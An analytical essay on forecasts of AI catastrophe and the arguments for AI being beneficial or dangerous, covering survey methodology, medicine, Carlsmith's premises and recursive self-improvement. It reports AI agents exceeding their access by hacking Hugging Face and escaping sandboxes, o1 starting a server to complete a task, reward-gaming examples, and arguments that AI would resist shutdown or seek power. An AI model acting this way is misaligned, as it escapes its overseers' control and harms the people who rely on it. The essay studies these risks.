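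Forecasters who give the same overall risk of catastrophe can seem to agree while disagreeing about how likely rapid AI progress is and how dangerous it would be. One forecaster might give rapid progress a 10% chance and think it would bring a 32% risk of catastrophe, while another gives it a 60% chance and thinks it would bring a 7% risk. If both put the risk at 2% with slower progress, both arrive at 5% overall. If they then learned that progress was rapid, the first would raise her estimate to 32% and might want governments to stop AI development, while the second would move only from 5% to 7%.

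Conditional forecasts can also be partly tested sooner. Nobody can check the 5% before 2100, but by the end of 2030 we will have a good idea of which column of the table applies. Faster progress might not by itself multiply the risk by five, because the US and China might also be racing each other in a world where AI advances that quickly, and some of the extra danger could come from the race. But both the worried and the unworried forecasters pointed to speed itself in their written reasons, since it would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

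AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. The best models have matched superforecasters on ordinary short-run questions, but the tournament is a reason not to assume that this skill extends to 2100. Much of what the models learned about AI risk also came from people who write about it. The same announcement misreports Amodei's vague 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

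### A misreported question

To combine the two conditional forecasts into an overall one, we would need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it by 2030. But the panel was actually asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of the progress made.

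The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should then expect "rapid" to get 36% of the votes. On the same assumptions, an expert who predicted a 23% share would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

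Probably few members did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and there is no way to separate them now.

The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question's design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the organisers can still score the forecast by counting votes. It also said that the mistake affected none of the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted the second. But a question that is easy to score can still fail to show what people believe, which is what most readers would have wanted to know here. To address this, titotal suggested asking for the probability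 directly and keeping the vote as a separate question. The conditional forecasts of 2026 don't depend on the disputed figure, because they assume from the start that progress is slow or rapid.

### One in fifteen million

The smallest probabilities in the table are the least trustworthy. The institute ran the experiment on small probabilities that Grace and colleagues cited. Members of the public gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when asked for a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were shown the odds of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning and asked to complete the phrase "1 in X".

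A percentage box encourages people to answer in whole numbers, while the examples give them a sense of scale but may also pull their answers down towards the odds of a lightning strike. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. Mammal species typically last around a million years, so the chance of one dying out in any given 77 years is very roughly 1 in 13,000. An answer of 1 in 15 million would imply that humanity is about a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, despite nuclear weapons. Most people probably have no settled opinion about such small chances, so their answers depend on how the question is asked.

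Even with practised forecasters, the difference between 0.08% and, say, 0.02% is not reliable. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is more reliable, because the same people gave both answers on the same scale, and any distortion from the format should affect both similarly.

### The panel against events

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected the panel's forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of them by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

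A 60% forecast is reasonable for an event that then happens, and it scores 0.16 under the rule described above. The timing was the larger error. A 20% chance by 2030, spread evenly over the years, is about 4% for the first year, when the event happened. A quarter of the experts had given it a 10% chance or less by 2030.

The panel's forecasts were too slow on other questions as well. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On the hardest section of a programming benchmark, the median expert forecast for 2026 was 14%. Soon after that forecasting round closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though that meant solving just five of fifteen problems, according to the Forecasting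 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

Todd, a panel member, argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that the doubters were wrong. He also reports his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave to a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. Ordinary AI researchers did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The leaders of AI companies, whose predictions the panel had mostly rejected, were too optimistic, but in Todd's view only slightly.

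The forecasters who expected the most from AI also got some things wrong. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and were slightly too high on a test of software repairs. But they expected three leading companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

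Most of the panel's errors concern what AI can do and how much people pay for it. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The difference between these two kinds of result matters for the risk forecasts because the rapid scenario is defined by capabilities, while a catastrophe or a cure also depends on how people use those capabilities.

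Panel members had begun to revise their views before the autumn's proofs. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. The median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If progress continues to exceed the panel's expectations, its conditional forecasts imply that it has underestimated both the risk of catastrophe, which it puts at 5%, and the gains in medicine and growth.

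## The argument that advanced AI will be mainly beneficial

The forecasting panel expects longer lives and faster growth if AI progress is rapid, but a median forecast doesn't include the reasons. The optimists' argument has three premises: AI will greatly speed up science, medicine and economic growth; the gains will reach most people; and societies can handle the dangers as they appear by ordinary means, such as engineering and regulation. The conclusion depends on all three, because even a new cure would do limited good if only the rich could afford it or if a catastrophe soon followed.

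### Faster science and medicine

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the best-known case that AI will greatly speed up science. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects biology to advance as much in the five to ten years after such a system arrives as it would have in 50 to 100 years with human researchers. That would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

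This compression follows from a single estimate, that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

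These observations have other explanations. Someone who makes one famous discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next. Biologists were also making progress during those 25 years. They noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but they needed an experiment with bacteria and viruses, published in 2007, to show that the sequences belonged to an immune system. The editing tool followed five years later. Amodei's geniuses might have ordered those experiments sooner, but they couldn't have skipped them. He accepts that experiments cause such delays, which is why he doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

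Proving unsolved theorems is one of the abilities by which Amodei defined powerful AI, and by that measure he was right that it could arrive as early as 2026. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Claude later cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the main open questions about the limits of efficient computation (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

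But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A system can write a proof, have a computer check it, and try again if it fails, thousands of times, without waiting for anything outside the machine. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between problems of this kind and open-ended ones, whose answers are harder to check. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

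Biology experiments are also limited by how quickly living things respond. *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) describes a Claude agent that chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates, calculated where in an epileptic mouse's brain it should go, and performed the injection. It then stopped itself when the equipment developed an error. An agent like this can work through the night and needs no surgeon, but the mouse's brain responds to the treatment no faster than before.

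Testing on people is the longest stage of drug development. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is the large, late stage of testing before a company asks for approval. The drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres and follow them for 52 weeks, and its main measure is how much lung capacity they lose in that time.

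Rentosertib's designers used AI far weaker than today's, so the pace of its development is not in itself evidence against Amodei. But a drug designed by his "country of geniuses" would face much the same trial, and a trial that tracks patients' decline over a year cannot be finished in a month, however intelligent the AI. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and making that AI more intelligent would save no more time.

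Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. His argument is consistent with the statistics, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If the average benefit is a quarter of the normal spread between patients, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the benefit is as large as the whole spread, the trial needs only about 16 in each group.

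But researchers also have to look for harm in a trial, and rare side effects are no easier to find when a drug is more effective. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, they must treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. The COVID vaccines, which Amodei cites because regulators approved them in nine months, went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. That speed was possible because governments had paid for doses in advance and the epidemic infected enough people to give an answer within months. A trial for a slow lung disease couldn't give an answer that quickly.

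Amodei also expects many drugs to go through trials in parallel, which helps if they treat different diseases. But a hundred promising drugs for the same rare lung-scarring disease, each with a trial like rentosertib's, would need 32,000 patients. Better animal models or simulations could rule out most of the drugs first, and he hopes that AI will supply these too. If it does, his estimate of five to ten years looks more plausible, but showing that a simulation predicts what happens in patients also takes trials.

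The 2026 results support the claim that AI can greatly speed up discovery, at least where a computer can check the answer, but they don't yet show that patients will notice the benefits within a decade.

### Who gets the gains

Amodei says he is less confident that the benefits will spread, because economies depend on institutions and on people's willingness to change in ways that laboratories don't. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He hopes perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His precedents include the top-down campaign that wiped out smallpox in the 1970s and the spread of mobile phones through Africa by ordinary commerce.

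The history of HIV treatment is less encouraging. From 1996, combinations of drugs made the infection a manageable disease for patients in rich countries, at more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a version for about $350 a year. In 2006 most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them, and many countries lacked the clinics, staff and money to provide them.

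Amodei hopes that developing countries' economies could grow by 20% a year, which he calls a dream scenario. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Ten years of such growth would raise an income of $2,000 per person to about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years would raise it to only about $5,000. The forecasting panel didn't expect growth in poorer countries to speed up much, even with rapid AI progress.

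The evidence is better in rich countries, where some benefits have already reached ordinary people. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun describes how neural networks that recognise images became the basis of automatic emergency braking within a few years. Such systems are now mandatory in Europe, and he credits them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. This is a good example for optimists because the brakes also protect pedestrians and people in other cars. But the systems reached every new car because governments required them, so their success is due as much to regulation as to the market.

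Access to AI is also wide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that publicly available models, including ones that anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the frontier. With rivals so close, companies will struggle to keep prices high for long. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for, since revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the superforecasters expected.

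Cheap AI helps people as consumers, but they also depend on wages. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. A firm that stops hiring beginners may not show up in national averages like these. Thompson also found that economic growth had been no better than average, so optimists who take comfort from the lack of job losses also have to admit that the promised growth hasn't appeared.

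Ownership matters more as AI does more of the work. In a country with an income of 100, workers might earn 60 in wages and the owners of companies, land and machines might receive 40. If AI doubles the country's income to 200 but the workers' share falls from 60% to 25%, total wages fall to 50 while the owners' income rises to 150. In this example, wages fall whenever the workers' share drops below 30%. Nobody knows whether AI would reduce the share that far, but an average growth rate wouldn't show it if it did.

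Governments could tax the owners or give everyone a stake. Amodei expects that voters in rich democracies will demand access to life-saving treatments and that markets will bring the prices down. He treats wealth inequality as a separate and harder problem. The claim that most people will gain is therefore partly a prediction about politics, and expertise in AI doesn't help much with that.

### Can ordinary means handle the dangers?

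Narayanan and Kapoor gave the most influential argument for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They claim that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic government action or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean predictable either.

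Some experts expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because a new method has to pass through several slow stages, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. A hospital may buy an excellent diagnostic system in a week but spend years working out who is liable for its mistakes and what its radiologists should do. The delay also gives people time to notice problems and correct them.

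A second part of the argument, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, divides intelligence into capability, or how well a system performs its tasks, and power, or how much it can change in the world. A model might analyze a bank's accounts better than any employee but be unable to move money without a person's approval. The bank can keep installing better models without giving them more authority. On this view, safety depends largely on what people allow AI to do, and more and more human work will consist of controlling it.

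People may have strong reasons to give the authority away, which is the argument's weak point. If a rival bank drops the approval step and serves its customers faster, the careful bank will feel pressure to follow. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, raises the same worry about profit and about the race between the US and China, either of which could get AI past the obstacles faster. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the more basic objection that recursive self-improvement could, within two to ten years, produce systems to which none of these limits apply.

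A capable AI system can also gain power that nobody chose to give it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody had decided to give them access. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers can obtain some kinds of authority by itself, so the bank's approval step depends on how secure the bank's software is.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about deliberate misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The argument doesn't rely on slow adoption because, they point out, an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. They contrast resilience with restricting access to powerful models, which they consider brittle because one cheap new training method could undo it.

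Optimists' best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find and repair the flaws first. Biological weapons require materials and practical skill as well as information, so optimists recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous supplies, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

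The history is less reassuring than it first appears. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Society could recover from those early attacks, but an engineered epidemic might do far more damage before anyone had learned from it. They also concede that resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the American government has been bad at. They argue well that ordinary measures could handle the dangers of misuse, but give much weaker reasons to think governments will adopt those measures in time.

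By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had shifted their emphasis. They now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, take the prospect of self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, and say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They still think that human organisations will set the pace, and they want resilience to become the centre of AI safety. Others dismissed the alarm over the year's events altogether. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that many of the worried young people at AI companies have never done real engineering. Some of them may lack that experience, but this doesn't explain how the agents got out.

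### LeCun's engineering argument

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did what their developers had asked, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better security would have prevented the incidents. But OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced companies in the field, still built a bad sandbox, so his explanation is reassuring only if someone will prevent similar incidents in the future.

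Unlike many sceptics, LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every field. He expects people to remain in charge, just as the head of a laboratory can direct researchers who are cleverer than she is. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a passage in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920. Engineers made aircraft reliable by refining them over decades, and he thinks they will do the same with AI. He expects mistakes to hurt some people, as plane crashes have, but not to wipe out humanity.

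Learning from failures works if the early ones are small enough to survive and visible enough to study. A crash destroys one aircraft, and investigators can examine the wreck while the rest of the fleet is grounded, but a fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy at once. LeCun replies that progress comes gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly be able to dominate people. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he repeated this in Seoul in October 2026 and said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In the same speech, he said that today's AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, because AI researchers write software.

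LeCun proposes a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. He says such systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). Developers fine-tune a language model by training it on examples of good and bad answers, and it may still misbehave in situations the examples didn't cover. An objective-driven system would instead predict the results of each possible action, score them against a built-in objective, and choose the action that scores best. Crest Africa quotes him as saying that hardwired guardrails would also limit its choices. For example, a household robot might have the objective of fetching coffee and a guardrail against running people over.

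Much then depends on whether engineers can write the right objective. Steve Byrnes, who works on this problem full-time, argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how. LeCun suggests in his paper that the machine could find human company, praise and joy rewarding. Byrnes replies that the machine might earn a perfect score by keeping people strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, deliriously thanking it. A planner that searches through a huge number of actions is especially likely to find some that score well but aren't what the engineers intended. Building the objective into hardware stops the machine from changing it, but also locks in any mistakes.

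Byrnes is criticising a few vague sentences in an early paper, and LeCun might well improve on them. Even so, the proposal does little to show that current AI is safe, because the systems companies sell today are mostly language models. When LeCun defended language models in Seoul, he said developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, which is the method his design is meant to replace.

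### Two kinds of optimism that don't fit together

Amodei is optimistic about AI's benefits but worried about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried and expect the benefits to arrive more slowly. The hope of cures within a decade conflicts with the hope of having plenty of time to deal with problems, because the obstacles that would delay a loss of control would also delay the cures. If hospitals, regulators and companies need decades to absorb AI, most of the medical progress Amodei expects won't reach patients on his schedule. If AI can overcome those obstacles in five to ten years, people will have much less time to notice what is going wrong.

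Suppose an optimist gives fast progress a 60% chance. She thinks societies would have a 95% chance of handling the dangers if AI spread slowly, but only a 70% chance if it spread fast. Her chance of getting both fast cures and safety is therefore 60% of 70%, or 42%. Multiplying 60% by 95% would give 57%, which is too high because the 95% applies only if AI spreads slowly.

The two positions are partly compatible. Kapoor and colleagues object when people point to slow clinical trials and end the discussion there. Like Amodei, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change. In principle, a country could remove obstacles to medicine, such as slow drug trials, and keep those that protect the country, such as human supervision of AI that runs a power grid. But commercial pressure could make it harder to choose well which obstacles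 to remove.

LeCun's argument could in theory support the more ambitious combination, since a machine that is safe by design would be safe even if society adopted it quickly. But he told Manyika that the advanced systems he has in mind still need a few conceptual breakthroughs, and the companies promising a fast revolution in medicine are building a different kind of system.

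## The argument that advanced AI will be dangerous

LeCun and other optimists expect engineers to keep control of the machines they build. The main opposing argument is that engineers could permanently lose control of very capable systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) splits this argument into six premises so that readers who reject the conclusion can find the step they doubt. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the AI Impacts survey.

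### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to include what they would gain from more power. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Calmer reader | More worried reader |
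|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
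| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 15% | 95% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 29% |

In Carlsmith's column, 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% comes to 5.1%. The other two columns belong to hypothetical readers who differ from him only on premises 3 and 5. The calmer reader thinks ordinary testing would expose most dangerous systems before anyone deployed them, and that a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith mentions both possibilities but finds them less convincing. The more worried reader thinks nobody knows how to give a machine reliable goals, and that people who failed to prevent the first disaster would also fail to contain it.

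A reader who changed only these two premises would have to be nearly certain of both to get close to 30%. But a reader who gives the six premises 90%, 90%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 95% also gets 30%, without being sure of any of them. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the separate premises. Someone who treated the first two premises as settled and kept his 2021 figures for the last four would now get about 10%. Those two are easier to treat as settled now that AI proves famous theorems and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that advanced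 AI would destroy humanity's future, this time without a deadline. He added that no company, including his new employer, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem.

### Why a system might seek power

Premises 3 and 4 depend largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to take some of the same steps. Being shut down would stop an AI system from reaching its goal whether it designs drugs, runs a shipping company or plays chess, and more computing power would help it in each case. A system could therefore resist shutdown without hating anyone, fearing death or having been programmed to survive. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against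 the people cleaning it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this reasoning conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent systems would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim is easy to accept, but a catastrophe requires the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might similarly have several goals that limit each other.

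An advanced AI's goals would depend on its training, and training has produced some strange results. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

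Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself lead to a catastrophe. But he asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent systems would go to such lengths, while Carlsmith's premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems do. If companies deploy thousands of different agents, a few badly trained ones could cause great damage. The well-behaved majority matters more for premise 5, because those agents could help people stop the others.

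### The case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. They consider this outcome close to certain. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they aren't worried about any existing system.

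Their argument starts from the fact that developers grow AI models through training and can't read a model's goals from its billions of numbers. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells their comparison with evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food and so left humans with a taste for sugar. Once people could make their own food, they satisfied that taste with sucralose, which contains no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might get that approval by drugging people once it had enough power, as in Byrnes's heroin example.

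Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that training AI to succeed will make it persistent. In one security exercise, a server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into wasn't running because of a mistake by the organisers. The model started the server itself and finished the task. They argue that a superintelligence with odd goals and this kind of persistence could harm people without being hostile to them, as people harm orangutans by clearing their forests. In their view it would certainly win a conflict with people, though nobody can say how, just as a chess program would beat a beginner with moves nobody can predict.

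Finally, they think people would get only one attempt, as with a space probe that engineers can't repair after launch, because methods that worked on weak AI might fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between weak and strong AI. If capabilities rise step by step, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. He also notes that nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, run tests and change their methods.

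Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence. The one-attempt argument makes this hard to fix, because it implies that good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence. If so, bad behaviour should be weak evidence too, yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite several examples of it.

The book tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, but its makers hardly test it, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus found this inattention implausible. When Claude and Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people were already watching for escaped AI systems, and Fortune (2026) had reported in September that anxiety about AI was at an all-time high. The story is only an illustration, so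 this doesn't refute the thesis, but it counts against the assumption that society would fail to notice the danger.

According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, people in AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree about whether humanity would die out.

### Does multiplying premises mislead?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces low answers almost regardless of the subject. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying six premises at 50% each gives only 1.6%. He adds that people tend to forget that the premises are connected. A world that ignores early warnings until AI does a trillion dollars of damage would probably respond badly to the damage too, so premise 5 should be more likely if premise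 4 is true.

Survival can also depend on several things going right. Soares gives an example in which humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might not need all three to survive, which seems right, since an excellent research effort could succeed in fifteen years.

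Avoiding extreme figures can just as easily make a risk look too large. Carlsmith's example of an unlikely chain of events is winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Giving each of the three events a 50% probability would put the whole chain at 12.5%, which is absurdly high. Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own argument. He writes that it describes a very specific way for things to go, that such visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses it with were already worried.

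Carlsmith and Soares mostly disagree about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to warnings. Their figures suggest that the number of premises matters less. Carlsmith gets about 5% with six premises and about 5% with a shorter version that has three, though he tried to keep the two consistent. Soares gets 69% with six and 77% with three. Changing the format moves Soares's estimate by eight points, but he and Carlsmith differ by more than sixty points in either format.

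### Faster progress, less time to correct mistakes

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly, and he expects people to see a good number of smaller failures before a really damaging one. Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to learn from them. Suppose developers need six months to find and repair a serious fault in a new model. If a successor arrives every year, they can repair the fault before building on that model. But if AI speeds up the research so that each cycle takes half as long as the last, the second takes six months and the third takes three. From the third cycle on, developers would be building on models whose faults they hadn't yet repaired.

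Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%, is mainly worried about a superintelligence that arises from self-improvement. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low. He also said that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when AI self-improvement would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI models more capable, which helps with the research. The acceleration continues if a 1% gain in the algorithms' efficiency raises the output of further improvements by more than 1%.

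For example, suppose the first effect raises research output by 0.4%. If the same gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 0.8% to research output, the second effect adds another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, so progress gradually slows unless companies add people or chips. If models became more useful to researchers, so that each 1% gain in capability added 1.4%, the total would be 1.1% and progress would speed up even without more people or chips.

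Algorithms have improved fast. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. But Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that research was not yet self-sustaining. They estimated that to reach that level, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, while engineers' reports suggested a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. They describe the calculation as rough and say the figure has been rising.

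*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI research with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the help that each improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains multiply from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Fast progress alone can't show whether AI research has crossed this threshold, because a company below 1 can still progress quickly by buying more chips, and one just above 1 may look ordinary for some time. Companies that are each below 1 can also exceed it together if they learn from one another.

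The case for bottlenecks is that research needs more than clever algorithms. Agents may lack the judgment to choose worthwhile experiments, experiments use scarce chips, and good training data may run short. AI could also become excellent at making code more efficient without improving as much at other work. The length of a development cycle also limits progress. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 2 and each generation takes six months, gains can't double more often than every six months, however many chips a company has.

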